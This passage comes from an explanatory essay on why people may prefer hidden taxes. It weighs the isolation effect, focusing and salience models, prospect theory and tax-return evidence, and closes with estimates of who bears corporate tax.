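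The questionnaire did make full compensation difficult. Keeping the poorest group's burden at 11.4% after three cuts would have required an income tax of about −19%, lower than any option offered. But only 12 people chose the most progressive option, so this limit cannot have constrained many participants.

A dislike of negative taxes is a better rival explanation. In a follow-up with 79 people, Baron and McCaffery offered distributions that held the poorest group's tax at zero. Some people who otherwise wanted steep taxes seem to have made them as progressive as possible without paying anyone, so their taxes became less progressive as the cuts grew. Baron and McCaffery concede that this partly explains why people fail to compensate for cuts. This dislike could be a considered objection to paying people through the tax system rather than a failure of attention. It could also be isolation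 again, if people object to the minus sign without considering what the payment is for.

In the follow-up, Baron and McCaffery also tried a simple remedy. On half the screens, they displayed the extra costs for each income group in the same format as the taxes, but this had no effect.

### A test outside taxation

An experiment on charitable giving comes closest to directly testing isolation against a rival explanation. Davis tested whether matching raises more than an equivalent rebate because people prefer matching or because they simply divide whatever sum they see.

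A match and a rebate are equivalent when the donor pays the same amount to get one dollar to the charity. With a match, a sponsor adds a fraction *m* to each dollar donated, so the donor pays 1/(1 + *m*) dollars. With a rebate, she gets back a fraction *r* of what she gives, so she pays 1 − *r* dollars. She pays 50 cents with either a 100% match or a 50% rebate.

In the usual version of the experiment, students get $8 or $12, decide how much to keep and how much to pass to a charity, and receive real money according to one of their decisions. Davis compared 43 students from an earlier study of this kind with 61 who did a new version. The new group divided the largest amount the charity could receive, instead of their own money. For a student with $12, when each dollar the charity received cost the student 50 cents, that amount was $24. If people simply prefer matching, then matching should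 raise more money in both versions. If they divide the sum in front of them and largely ignore the rest, that advantage should disappear in the new version.

| Student with $12 | Subsidy | Share of displayed sum given | Charity receives, as a share of $12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divides own $12 | 100% match | 41% | 82% |
| Divides own $12 | 50% rebate | 44% | 44% |
| Divides charity's possible $24 | 100% match | 55% | 110% |
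| Divides charity's possible $24 | 50% rebate | 58% | 116% |

Matching's advantage did disappear in the new version. In the usual version, students gave away about two-fifths of their $12 under either subsidy, close to the 38% they gave with no subsidy. The charity got twice as much under matching because the sponsor doubled the gift. In the new version, students gave away a little over half of the $24 under either subsidy, and the small difference in the charity's receipts was not significant.

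This is stronger evidence than a finding that people ignored something, because Davis changed what people were dividing and the result changed as the isolation account predicts. It isn't conclusive, because the new version also made the two subsidies look more alike, which gave anyone with a mild liking for matching less to react to. Davis also warns that isolation is almost bound to appear in a long or complex task and may be weaker outside the laboratory. He cites a fundraising campaign that Dean Karlan and John List studied, in which the offer of a match raised the average amount given by 19%. This suggests donors paid some attention to the subsidy, though matches of two or three dollars per dollar given worked no better than a match of one dollar.

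### Does "isolation" explain anything?

McCaffery and Baron admit that the isolation effect "may not be a deep explanation". Saying that people neglected a fact because it was out of view is circular if their neglect is the only evidence that it was out of view.

They suggest several possible causes. People may react to the most striking feature of a problem. They may have a habit of ignoring side information, which usually serves them well. Or they may feel that they ought to decide only what they were asked to decide. The cause matters because a reminder might help in the first two cases, but would not help someone who has deliberately set the other facts aside. Some participants in the spending study may have done this, since the question was about the fairest distribution of *income taxes* and they may have taken it literally.

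Researchers outside tax have proposed more specific mechanisms. *Side effects may include* links the neglect of consequences to basic limits on thinking, and to evidence that people focused on a goal or cue overlook other things that matter. Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026), in *Getting the Picture*, model a person who can connect only a few pieces of information at once. Such a person can know every relevant fact and still fail to see what follows, which fits someone who correctly states the cost of a spending cut and then leaves it out. Their theory would also suggest that people neglect a business tax more when there are more steps between the tax and its effect on their own finances, though it is a general theory of reasoning and not an account of these experiments.

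The view can be tested even without a mechanism. If people overlook who bears a tax because they aren't shown this, telling them should weaken their preference for the hidden tax, and presenting the taxes and their effects as a single total should remove that preference.

Reminders have not worked very well. Prompts had only a slight effect in the insurance experiment, and displaying the costs of spending cuts had none. In an earlier charity experiment, Davis and his colleagues told people the net consequences of their choices, which reduced the advantage of matching without eliminating it. Davis describes a similar result from Richard Harris and Mary Joyce. Their participants tended to split equally whatever they were asked to divide, whether a partnership's profits or its expenses, even though equal expenses left the partners with very unequal profits. Telling participants about these consequences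 helped only partly.

Changing the quantity people decide on has worked much better. When people set the total tax, they gave nearly the same answer whatever the existing tax was. When they divided what the charity would receive, charities did equally well from both subsidies. These results suggest a narrower version of the view, in which people apply a rule of thumb, such as a fair rate or a fair share, to whatever quantity the question asks for, and then correct too little for everything else, including facts printed next to the question.

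That version is easier to refute. In the payroll-tax test suggested earlier, people could choose between two household budgets, one for each version of the tax, that end with the same take-home pay. If isolation fully explains the preference for the employer's version, they should be indifferent. If they still preferred it, the reason might be one that McCaffery and Baron also suggest, that people mind a hidden tax less when they never felt the money was theirs. A worker could feel that way about her employer's payroll tax even if she understood that it lowered her wage.

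To settle this, a study would have to make the burden part of the options themselves. A quiz would not be enough, since the participants in the spending study could state the costs and still not use them.

The result hardest to explain on this view is that McCaffery and Baron's participants liked a business tax more when it was unclear who would bear it. Someone who never thinks about who bears the tax has no reason to prefer that uncertainty. Isolation could explain the preference if people find it harder to picture a burden that falls on nobody in particular, but that is an extra assumption that needs its own evidence.

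## Models in which a large, visible loss gets extra weight

On the isolation view, a household leaves the effects of a business tax out of its comparison. But McCaffery and Baron's participants partly allowed for an existing tax when they set another, so they seem to have noticed it but given it too little weight. Economists have built formal models of such partial attention, which can be used to calculate how much extra a household would pay to avoid a visible tax. One of these models also gives uncertainty a role, which the isolation view does not.

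### One levy or 120 price rises

Kőszegi and Szeidl, in *A Model of Focusing in Economic Choice* (2013), assume that people pay most attention to the respects in which their options differ most. They treat each option as a list of attributes, such as a product's price and quality, or the payments due on different dates. A person with no bias adds up the utility of all the attributes and picks the option with the highest total. In the model, she first multiplies the utility of each attribute by a weight:

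Focus-weighted utility = g(Δ₁)u₁ + g(Δ₂)u₂ + …

Here Δ is the range of an attribute, meaning the difference in utility between the best and worst options on it. Because g increases with Δ, a large difference counts for more than its size warrants.

The main example is a laptop that costs either $899 now or $39 a month for 24 months, which comes to $936. Paying at once is cheaper, but the $899 stands out more than any of the monthly payments, so a buyer may choose the monthly plan even if she has the cash.

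A hidden tax can work in the same way. Suppose a household can choose between a single levy of $1,200 and a business tax that raises 120 of the prices it pays by $10 each. Both cost it $1,200. Let each dollar lost reduce utility by one unit, treat each price rise as a separate attribute, and let g(Δ) be the square root of Δ. The weight is √1,200, or about 34.6, on the levy and √10, or about 3.2, on each price rise. Each dollar of the levy therefore gets about 11 times as much weight as a dollar of the hidden tax.

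The household doesn't accept a hidden tax 11 times as large, though, because bigger price rises also attract more attention. It switches to the levy when the price rises reach about $49 each, or $5,900 in total. (If the tax grew by spreading to more products, with each price rise still at $10, the limit would be about $13,100.)

For a hidden tax in *n* equal parts, square-root weights give a limit of $1,200 × *n*^(1/3). The square root is an arbitrary choice, and Kőszegi and Szeidl knew of no direct evidence on the form of g. A much flatter function, such as Δ to the power 0.1, gives much lower limits:

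| Parts of the hidden tax | Limit with g(Δ) = Δ^0.5 | Limit with g(Δ) = Δ^0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| 12 | about $2,750 | about $1,500 |
| 120 | about $5,900 | about $1,850 |

When the advantages and disadvantages of two options are equally concentrated, as in the first row, the model predicts no bias, whatever the form of g. A household choosing between a $1,200 levy and a single $1,300 price rise would correctly pick the levy.

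The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as an attribute, which the model does not define. For choices over time, Kőszegi and Szeidl suggest treating each date as an attribute. If the 120 price rises fall evenly over a year and the household treats each month as an attribute, the hidden tax has 12 parts of $100. If an employer withholds the income tax from monthly pay, the visible tax has 12 parts of $100 too, and the model gives no reason to prefer either. So the model applies better to a tax people pay in one lump sum than to one employers deduct from every payslip.

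Presentation can also change what people treat as an attribute. In Kőszegi and Szeidl's example, a seller might describe the laptop plan as $1.28 a day, while a friend might point out that it costs $936. They expect the daily price to make the plan more attractive and the total to make it less so, but they leave such effects out of their formal model.

They discuss taxes only as an illustration. In their example, a taxpayer can evade $80 in tax at a cost of 10 cents to each of 1,000 other people. The total harm is $100, so someone who cares about others as much as herself should pay. She may evade anyway, because her $80 is concentrated while the harm is spread over many people. The same person might oppose evasion by 100 people, since each of the others would then lose $10.

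### Eight days of work for one restaurant voucher

Dertwinkel-Kalt, Gerhardt and colleagues (2021) ran the best test of this prediction in *Concentration Bias in Intertemporal Choice*. They asked people to trade extra work on eight days for a more valuable restaurant voucher, valid on one later day. The work was turning sequences of numbers into letters. Everyone already had to do between 115 and 143 of these tasks on each workday.

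To estimate how much work a person would accept without the bias, the researchers first gave each participant eight balanced choices. In each, she revealed how many extra tasks she would do on a single day to add about €3 to the voucher. In the unbalanced choice that followed, she could do extra work on all eight days and receive all eight raises, €23.80 in total. The computer started from her earlier answers, so a person without the bias would accept the same number of tasks per day as before. Three people in each session of about 30 had to carry out one of their choices, and they also received €100 for doing so.

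The 100 participants accepted about 38 extra tasks a day in the balanced choices. In the unbalanced choice they accepted about 76, and 88% of them accepted more than before. Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues report this as a 22.4% increase in willingness to work, but that percentage includes the compulsory tasks, and willingness to do extra work roughly doubled. About a quarter of participants reached the upper limit of the scale, so the average depends partly on how one estimates their answers, but the lowest estimate is still a 19% increase.

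Square-root weights predict a doubling for a loss split into eight equal parts, if every task is equally unpleasant (8^(1/3) = 2). That makes the $5,900 in the tax example a bit less far-fetched, although going from eight parts to 120 is a big extrapolation.

However, much of the effect came from how the voucher was displayed. When another group saw it as a sum of nine small amounts instead of one figure of €31.30, the increase in work was 7.5% rather than 22.4%. Weights that fit this smaller effect would lower the limit for 120 price rises to around $2,300. People seem to underweight costs that are spread over time, but they do this far more when the benefit is shown as a single total and the costs are not.

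Changing preferences are unlikely to explain the bias. When other participants repeated one of the balanced choices instead of making the unbalanced one, they accepted slightly less work than before. The bias also appeared when the reward was a donation to charity (13.5%).

In a separate experiment, people divided money between an earlier and a later payment. On average, they put 5.7 percentage points less of their budget into the later payment when it was split into several instalments, and 6.8 points more when the earlier payment was split instead. The bias grew with the number of instalments, from 3.7 points for two to 8.1 for eight. The focusing model predicts this pattern, but the effect is far smaller than the doubling of overtime.

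Deer, Ellingsrud and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report*, recomputed the five main results from the original data and confirmed them. This rules out most calculation errors, but they did not repeat the study with new participants.

Andersson and colleagues, in *Differences Attract*, used a different method and found support for focusing. When they added options that widened the range of an existing option's strongest attribute, people chose the existing option more often. The effect shrank when participants saw numbers instead of graphs or had to wait before answering. Tax proposals usually come as numbers, and voters can take weeks to think about them, so focusing may affect votes less than it affects quick choices in a laboratory.

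### The opposite prediction

A $10 saving feels smaller on a $1,000 purchase than on a $100 one. *A Model of Relative Thinking* (Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2019) builds on this intuition. The model has nearly the same form as Kőszegi and Szeidl's, but the weight on an attribute *falls* as its range widens. The weight falls slowly enough that a larger difference still matters more in total than a smaller one.

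This reverses the result for the levy and the 120 price rises. If the weight is 1/√Δ, the household feels the small price rises 11 times as strongly as the levy, and would choose the hidden tax only if it cost less than $10 in total. That figure is not a realistic estimate, but it shows that the case for focusing depends on an assumption that other economists have reversed with some success.

Bushong and colleagues asked people to imagine buying a $500 phone and being offered $5 off for completing a 15-minute survey. One group had expected to pay between $490 and $510, the other between $190 and $810. The first group had also expected a wider range of times in the shop, and was more willing to do the survey, as relative thinking predicts. Somerville (2022), in *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice*, tested the two models against each other by varying the prices of better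 and worse versions of products. People bought more when a price increase widened the range, which again favours relative thinking. Somerville estimates that adding a seemingly irrelevant option raised the average participant's willingness to pay by around 17%.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Yakushiji (2026) concludes in *Relative thinking*, a survey of the experiments, that effects which are robust in hypothetical choices are less stable when the rewards are real. The theory of relative thinking also predicts the opposite of what Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues found with real work.

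Bushong and colleagues suggested that the conflicting results could depend on how many attributes people compare. With only two, people can attend to both, and a fixed difference looks small against a wide range. With many, they can't attend to everything, so they look at the ones that vary most. Bondi, Csaba and colleagues (2025), in *Range Effects in Economic Choice*, tested this by asking 1,603 people to rank four work contracts. Two contracts stayed the same, one paying 2.20 for 9 tasks and the other 2.70 for 12. The other two were varied to widen either the range of pay or the range of effort. When the range of pay is wide, people who focus on the attribute that varies most should like the better-paid of the two fixed contracts more, while relative thinkers should like it less.

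When contracts included only pay and one kind of task, the ranges made no detectable difference. When Bondi and colleagues added two more kinds of task to every contract, they found a large focusing effect. They also found one in the simple version when people had to answer quickly. This supports only half of the proposed reconciliation, because focusing appeared in the more complex choice but relative thinking did not appear in the simple one.

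A household that actually compared a levy with 120 price rises would face a very complex choice, and focusing seems more likely to apply there. But McCaffery and Baron's participants saw only a short description of each tax. If they never thought of the price rises, the weights on those rises are irrelevant, and isolation is the simpler explanation.

### The chance of paying nothing

So far the household has known what the hidden tax will cost it. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, apply a similar idea to gambles. In their model, people give extra weight to the possible outcomes in which their options contrast most sharply. If one option pays *x* in some state of the world and the other pays *y*, they suggest measuring the salience of that state by

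σ(x, y) = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + θ)

where θ is a small positive number. Salience rises with the difference between the payoffs, but a given difference is less salient when both payoffs are far from zero. A person notices the step from $0 to $1,000 more than the step from $1,000 to $2,000.

Take the earlier choice between an income tax of $1,000 and a business tax with an even chance of costing $2,000 or nothing. With θ = 0.1, a value Bordalo and colleagues use, salience is as follows:

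| Who bears the business tax | Loss from income tax | Loss from business tax | Salience | True probability | Decision weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This household | $1,000 | $2,000 | 0.33 | 50% | 41% |
| Others | $1,000 | $0 | 1.00 | 50% | 59% |

The model calculates decision weights by multiplying the probability of the most salient state by δ and that of the next by δ², then rescaling the results to add up to one. A δ of 1 means no distortion. The table uses 0.7, which Bordalo and colleagues find consistent with several well-known experiments.

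The household thus acts as if it had only a 41% chance of paying. It treats the business tax as a sure loss of about $824 and prefers it to the $1,000 income tax. It would keep this preference until its true chance of paying $2,000 reached 59%, at which point the business tax would cost it $1,176 on average. (Prospect theory predicts the same choice through the way people value losses.)

Unlike isolation, this explanation gives a reason to like a tax more when it is unclear who will pay. The household thinks about who bears the tax but focuses too much on the possibility of escaping it. A concave utility function would work against the effect, and Bordalo and colleagues say this concavity could help explain why people are less consistently risk seeking over losses than a simple version of their model implies.

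However, the model doesn't directly cover a corporate tax, because it requires known probabilities and the tax doesn't offer them. Its authors explicitly leave unknown probabilities for future work. One of their main tests also used gains rather than losses. It consisted of 35 choices between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average, and at least 70 people answered each one. The results supported the model, but they don't show how people treat an uncertain tax bill.

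### What remains untested on taxes

These experiments used work, vouchers, donations, payments, products and lotteries, and none asked people to choose between taxes. The closest tax evidence for focusing is McCaffery and Baron's borderline finding that people judged proposals slightly fairer when the tax was split into two parts. The focusing model predicts this, but people who failed to add the parts together would have answered the same way. McCaffery and Baron's uncertain-payer result is in the direction salience theory predicts, but it doesn't test the theory's formula or weights.

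The models also cannot explain why people who understand a partially hidden tax would prefer it. A worker who knows that she bears the whole payroll tax faces the same certain loss on the same paydays whether she or her employer owes it, so neither focusing theory nor salience theory predicts that she would prefer her employer to owe it.

An experiment could test whether focusing or isolation explains the preference for hidden taxes. Researchers could ask people to choose between a $1,200 levy and a business tax that costs them $1,200 in higher prices, with every price rise listed on the screen. Some participants would see one rise of $1,200, others 12 of $100 or 120 of $10. If people prefer hidden taxes only because they don't see the burden, the list should remove the preference in all three groups. If focusing is responsible, the preference should remain despite the list and grow with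 the number of price rises. Relative thinking predicts that people would prefer the levy instead.

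## The view that people take risks to avoid a sure loss

People often take risks to avoid a sure loss, so a household could prefer a business tax to an income tax even if it knows it may end up bearing the business tax. This explanation comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point (usually what they have now) instead of as levels of wealth.

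Reference points could also explain the preference for hidden taxes more simply. People who never felt that they had the money may not count the tax as a loss at all. This explanation is easy to confuse with risk-taking because both involve losses, but the two can't both describe the same person's view of the same tax, because someone who doesn't feel that a business tax could cost her anything isn't gambling when she chooses it.

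### Money that never felt like one's own

McCaffery and Baron think people prefer fully hidden taxes partly because they never realise they had the money. They connect this to the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. For example, people usually want more money to give up a mug than they would pay for the same mug.

This could also apply to the employer's payroll tax. The worker in the earlier example sees $3,000 taken out of her pay if she owes the tax, but never sees the money if her employer owes it. In that case, she may think of the $3,000 as a raise she didn't get, and people mind missing a gain less than suffering a loss. She could fully understand the tax and still want her employer to owe it, which is hard to explain by isolation, focusing or salience.

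The endowment explanation works less well for taxes that raise prices. A shopper who used to pay $3.00 for a loaf of bread and now pays $3.30 will probably feel the increase as a loss, though she may not connect it to the tax. The explanation also implies that the income tax is less transparent than it seems. American employers withhold most of it from paychecks, so employees never have that money in hand either. If they think of their take-home pay as what they own, an income tax that employers have withheld for years should hardly bother them unless it rises.

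The insurance experiment did not measure whether people felt the money had been theirs, so it can't show how much of the preference comes from that feeling.

### How prospect theory values a possible loss

Now take a household that does see the business tax as a possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, give formulas for how people value such gambles. A gain or loss of *x* dollars has the value

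v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

People then multiply the value of a loss by a decision weight, which differs from its probability *p*:

w(p) = p^0.69 / [p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69]^(1/0.69)

A chance *p* of losing *x*, and otherwise losing nothing, is therefore worth w(p) × v(−x).

The exponent of 0.88 represents *diminishing sensitivity*, meaning that each further dollar lost hurts a bit less than the one before. Losing $2,000 feels only 1.84 times as bad as losing $1,000, which makes risking the larger loss more attractive. The decision weights also favour the gamble when the probability of loss is high, but not when it is low. A certain loss counts in full, while a 50% chance of a loss counts as about 45% and a 5% chance as about 11%.

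The 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the extra weight people give to losses compared with gains. It is probably the best-known number in prospect theory, but it doesn't affect a choice between two losses, because it multiplies the values of the income tax and the business tax equally. Loss aversion can explain why people would rather miss a raise than pay a tax, but not why they would rather risk losing $2,000 than lose $1,000 for certain.

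### The odds of paying

The government in the original example needs an average of $1,000 from each household. A sure loss of $1,000 has a value of about −982. Suppose first that the business tax will cost half of all households $2,000 each. An even chance of losing $2,000 has a value of about −821, so a household prefers the business tax.

Now suppose the whole tax will fall on 5% of households, at $20,000 each. The average cost is still $1,000, but the gamble now has a value of about −1,528, and the household prefers the income tax. Losing $20,000 feels only about 14 times as bad as losing $1,000, but the household gives the 5% chance more than twice its proper weight.

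| Chance of paying the business tax | Bill for those who pay | Decision weight | Value of the gamble | Equivalent sure loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $20,000 | 11% | −1,528 | $1,652 |
| 10% | $10,000 | 17% | −1,268 | $1,336 |
| 25% | $4,000 | 29% | −976 | $993 |
| 50% | $2,000 | 45% | −821 | $815 |
| 90% | $1,111 | 77% | −835 | $832 |

When the average cost is the same, the household prefers the business tax only if w(p) is less than p^0.88, which happens when its chance of paying is above roughly 25%. So prospect theory predicts a taste for hidden taxes only among people who think they have a substantial chance of paying. If a tax on business is likely to miss them but could be ruinous if it doesn't, they should prefer the open tax. (In practice nobody knows these probabilities, which complicates the prediction.)

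This view would explain why the same people buy insurance and vote for business taxes. Insurance usually covers unlikely losses, to which people give too much weight. But a household that thinks it has an even chance of bearing a tax gives that chance too little weight.

The odds can also distinguish prospect theory from the salience theory of the previous section. Under the salience formula, with the same parameter values as before, the most striking contrast would still be between paying $1,000 and paying nothing. The household would therefore treat the 5% chance of losing $20,000 as a sure loss of about $711 and still choose the business tax.

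These examples all assume that some households escape the tax completely, but a real business tax probably costs most households something through wages or prices. If a household instead expects to lose either $500 or $1,500, with equal probability, it finds the business tax as bad as a sure loss of about $938. It still prefers the business tax, but by only $62, compared with $185 when it had a chance of losing nothing.

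People's willingness to gamble also depends on whether they see the income tax as a loss. Kahneman and Tversky noted in 1984 that people may accept a bad outcome more easily if they think of it as a cost rather than an uncompensated loss. The tax in the example pays for health insurance, and a household that thinks of the $1,000 as the price of that insurance may have little urge to gamble.

### Choices between hypothetical losses

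Kahneman and Tversky gave people four choices between losses in their 1979 study, along with four matching choices between gains. The sums were again in Israeli pounds:

| Riskier option | Safer option | Chose riskier option (losses) | Chose riskier option (gains) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 92% | 20% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 42% | 65% |
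| 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 92% | 14% |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 30% | 73% |

In each row, the majority changed sides when gains became losses. Kahneman and Tversky called this the *reflection effect*. The first row is closest to the choice between taxes. Almost everyone preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, although the gamble costs 3,200 on average. (A smaller majority, 69%, gambled in the problem that began with a bonus of 2,000.)

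The second row divides both probabilities in the first row by four. Under expected utility theory, this should not change anyone's preference, yet the share of people risking the larger loss fell from 92% to 42%. Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight people give to certainty, also seen in the two-stage game, the *certainty effect*. It makes a sure loss more painful too. This suggests that much of a business tax's appeal would depend on the alternative. Someone choosing between two taxes would have less reason to take the riskier one if she might avoid either.

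In the last two rows, the riskier and safer options have the same average loss, but most people chose the riskier option only when the probabilities were high. With tiny probabilities, 70% chose the smaller loss. Both options in those rows are uncertain, so these results don't show how people compare a small chance of a large loss with a sure loss.

Tversky and Kahneman did make that comparison in the experiment behind their 1992 formulas. They asked 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford to choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts, to find the sure amount that each student considered equal to the gamble. The median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as a sure loss of $14, well above the average losses of $5 and $4. A 50% chance of losing $200 was only as bad as a sure loss of $89, although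 the average loss is $100. A 25% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $23.50, close to the average loss of $25.

The pattern was quite consistent across students: 87% of their choices were risk seeking when the probability of a loss was 50% or more, and 80% were risk averse when it was 10% or less. But the formula somewhat overstates the attraction of an even-odds gamble. If the median answer of $89 scales up, the household would treat an even chance of losing $2,000 as a sure loss of $890, not $815. Scaling up to $2,000 is also a considerable extrapolation, since the students never considered losing more than $400 and did not lose any real money.

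Taking risks with losses can leave people with a worse combination of choices. Kahneman and Tversky asked 150 people to make two decisions together:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Of the people asked, 73% took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether people win or lose, but only 3% made them. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one. Voters could make a similar mistake if a government offers them a sure benefit and a choice of taxes to pay for it, and they consider the benefit and the tax separately.

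### The replication in 19 countries

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, repeated 17 of the 1979 problems with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They updated the sums of money but otherwise kept the problems the same. In the pooled data, 15 of the 16 problems that had produced a clear majority in 1979 produced one in the same direction, though most of the effects were smaller.

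The reflection effect did worst, replicating in 73% of the tests across countries. But this average covers very different results. The reversal in the first row of the table, between a sure gain and a sure loss, appeared in all 19 countries. The reversal in the second row appeared in only 16% of them, mainly because people no longer had much preference between those options for either gains or losses. The switch between the last two rows, from taking risks with likely losses to avoiding them with unlikely ones, also appeared everywhere. So the results that matter most for hidden taxes held up well, at least for hypothetical choices. (Whether people would show the same preference if they stated a price instead of choosing is a separate question.)

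These results describe majorities. Ruggeri and colleagues compared each person's answers to pairs of related problems and found that prospect theory fitted 91% of the pairs, but expected utility theory could explain nearly half of them equally well. Some people accept a sure loss, and the replication is not evidence that a given voter will gamble on a tax just because most people would.

### Taxpayers who owe a balance

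Tax returns provide evidence from people with real money at stake. Each spring, American taxpayers work out whether they paid too much or too little income tax the previous year. Most get a refund, and the rest pay the difference. Saving another $10 in tax is worth $10 to either group, so by the classical rule both groups should try about equally hard to save it. But if people see a refund as a gain and a payment as a loss, those who owe money should try harder.

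Suppose a taxpayer could save $10 by looking for a receipt, but would only make the effort for at least $15. She won't look if she is due a refund. But if she owes money and losses count twice as much as gains, saving $10 is worth as much to her as gaining $20, so she looks. Once her balance reaches zero, she has no reason to keep looking. Loss aversion therefore predicts that unusually many people will end up with a balance close to zero, and that everyone who still owes money will have reduced their tax by more than they would have if they were due a refund.

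Rees-Jones (2018), in *Quantifying Loss-Averse Tax Manipulation*, found both patterns in 229,116 US tax returns for 1979–90: a sharp spike at zero and an excess of returns on either side of it. Rees-Jones estimated that taxpayers who owed money reduced their tax by about $34 more, in 2016 dollars, than those due a refund. The amount per household is small, but if people due a refund tried as hard to reduce their tax as those who owed money, the US government would lose about $3.7 billion a year.

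This estimate comes from the shape of the distribution, because tax returns don't show how hard people tried to reduce their tax. It depends on what the distribution is assumed to look like without loss aversion. Still, Rees-Jones got estimates between about $34 and $41 when grouping the balances into wider or narrower ranges, or leaving out more or fewer extreme values.

Several other explanations seem less likely. People short of cash might try harder to avoid a payment, but the effect was largest among taxpayers with high incomes, and it was still about $30 among those who reported interest on savings every year. Some people may wrongly believe that owing any money leads to a penalty, but the effect remained among people who had owed money before and so had a chance to learn otherwise. It also appeared whether or not people paid a preparer, although it was larger among those who prepared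 their own returns. People may read the form more carefully when they owe money, but that would not explain why so many stop once the balance they owe reaches zero.

Sweden provides a cleaner test because its tax agency sends people a preliminary balance before they file. Engström, Nordblom and colleagues (2015), in *Tax Compliance and Loss Aversion*, studied 3.6 million taxpayers for the 2006 income year and found that people were much more likely to claim deductions if they owed money. The deductions were for "other expenses" of earning a wage, such as tools or safety clothes, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Loss evasion and tax aversion* (Engström, Nordblom and colleagues, 2011). When the tax agency audited random samples of these claims, it rejected 90–95% of them.

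People who owe money might differ in other ways from people due a refund, so Engström and colleagues made use of rounding in Sweden's withholding system. Swedish municipalities have tax rates such as 30.83% or 31.12%, but employers withhold tax at the nearest whole percentage. People therefore tend to pay too much during the year if their municipality's rate is 30.83%, and too little if it is 31.12%. Using only this accidental variation, the economists estimated that 9.2% of people would claim the deduction if they owed money, compared with 4.2% if they were due a refund.

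The ratio of these figures is 2.17, close to Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25. Engström and colleagues interpret it as a measure of loss aversion, which is correct only if the trouble and guilt of making a claim are spread evenly across the population, from zero up to some maximum. Rees-Jones proves that, in his similar model, the strength of loss aversion cannot be inferred from tax returns without knowing how burdensome it is for people to reduce their tax. A simpler comparison in the Swedish data, without the rounding method, gives a ratio of 1.43. The evidence that people try harder when they owe money is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number for loss aversion.

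Neither study shows that taxpayers gamble to escape a sure loss. The Swedish deduction involved almost no risk, since the tax agency rarely audited small claims and did not fine people whose small claims it rejected. Rees-Jones looked for diminishing sensitivity, one of prospect theory's two explanations for gambling. It should make people with small balances especially keen to get just past zero, leaving a gap among those who owe a little, but he found no such gap. Without diminishing sensitivity, the household in the example would find an even chance of losing $2,000 as bad as a sure loss of $908, and would prefer the business tax only if the chance of paying were above roughly 38%.

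The tax returns fit the endowment explanation better, though they show how hard people try to reduce a tax, not which tax they would vote for. If two people owe the same tax for the year but one person's employer withheld too little, that person is the one who looks for deductions. People seem to mind a tax less when someone else has already handed over the money.

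## The view that preferring a hidden tax can be reasonable

A household may prefer a business tax because it expects to pay less of it, even if it has no taste for gambling and overlooks nothing. The expected saving can be tiny. The household in the first example slightly preferred a sure tax of $1,000 to a 50% chance of losing $2,000. If it puts its chance of paying just below 49.5%, its expected loss falls below about $990 and the business tax is the better choice.

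The more a household could lose to the hidden tax, the lower its expected loss must be for preferring that tax to be reasonable. If the tax will cost either $500 or $1,500, an expected loss of $997 is low enough. If it could cost $20,000, the expected loss must be below about $790, so the household must believe its chance of paying is under 4% rather than 5%.

Most people can pay less than the average, even though not everyone can. Suppose business owners bear 75% of the $10 billion tax, workers bear the rest, spread equally across all households, and one household in ten owns all the businesses. The owners then lose $7,750 each and everyone else loses $250. Nine households in ten would be right to prefer this tax to a levy of $1,000 per household.

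### Who bears a business tax

That 75% is close to what the US Congressional Budget Office assumes. It allocates 75% of corporate income taxes to households in proportion to their income from capital, such as dividends, and 25% in proportion to their income from work.

Other estimates differ a lot. Suárez Serrato and Zidar, in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?*, compared US states and found that landowners bear a substantial share. Winter, Doerrenberg and colleagues (2024) surveyed German firms and found that they cover much of a tax increase by cutting investment or drawing on reserves and debt. Salmon (2025), in *Who Really Pays?*, argues that official models understate the burden on workers and customers, and cites a 2020 working paper on retail prices which estimates that customers bear more than half of the tax.

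The last column below applies each estimate to the $1,000 example, for a household with average earnings and spending but no shares or property:

| Estimate | Owners | Workers | Customers | Other | Cost to the household |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBO | 75% | 25% | – | – | $250 |
| Suárez Serrato and Zidar | 40% | 30–35% | – | landowners, 25–30% | $300–350 |
| Winter and colleagues | 23% | 17% | 18% | investment, reserves, debt and so on, 43% | $350 plus some of the 43% |
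| Retail-price study cited by Salmon | 20% | 28% | 52% | – | $800 |

These studies cover different taxes in different places, so the dollar figures are rough. But this household could lose less than $990 under all four estimates.

Some estimates put more of the tax on workers. Salmon also cites a 2009 report by Robert Carroll in which wages eventually fall by more than $2 for each extra dollar of corporate tax. Much of the disagreement is about how easily capital can move abroad. If investors leave when taxes rise, workers have less equipment, so they become less productive and earn less. In a model by Jane Gravelle and Kent Smetters that Salmon describes, workers bear 25% of the tax if investment stays at home and up to 79% in a fully open economy.

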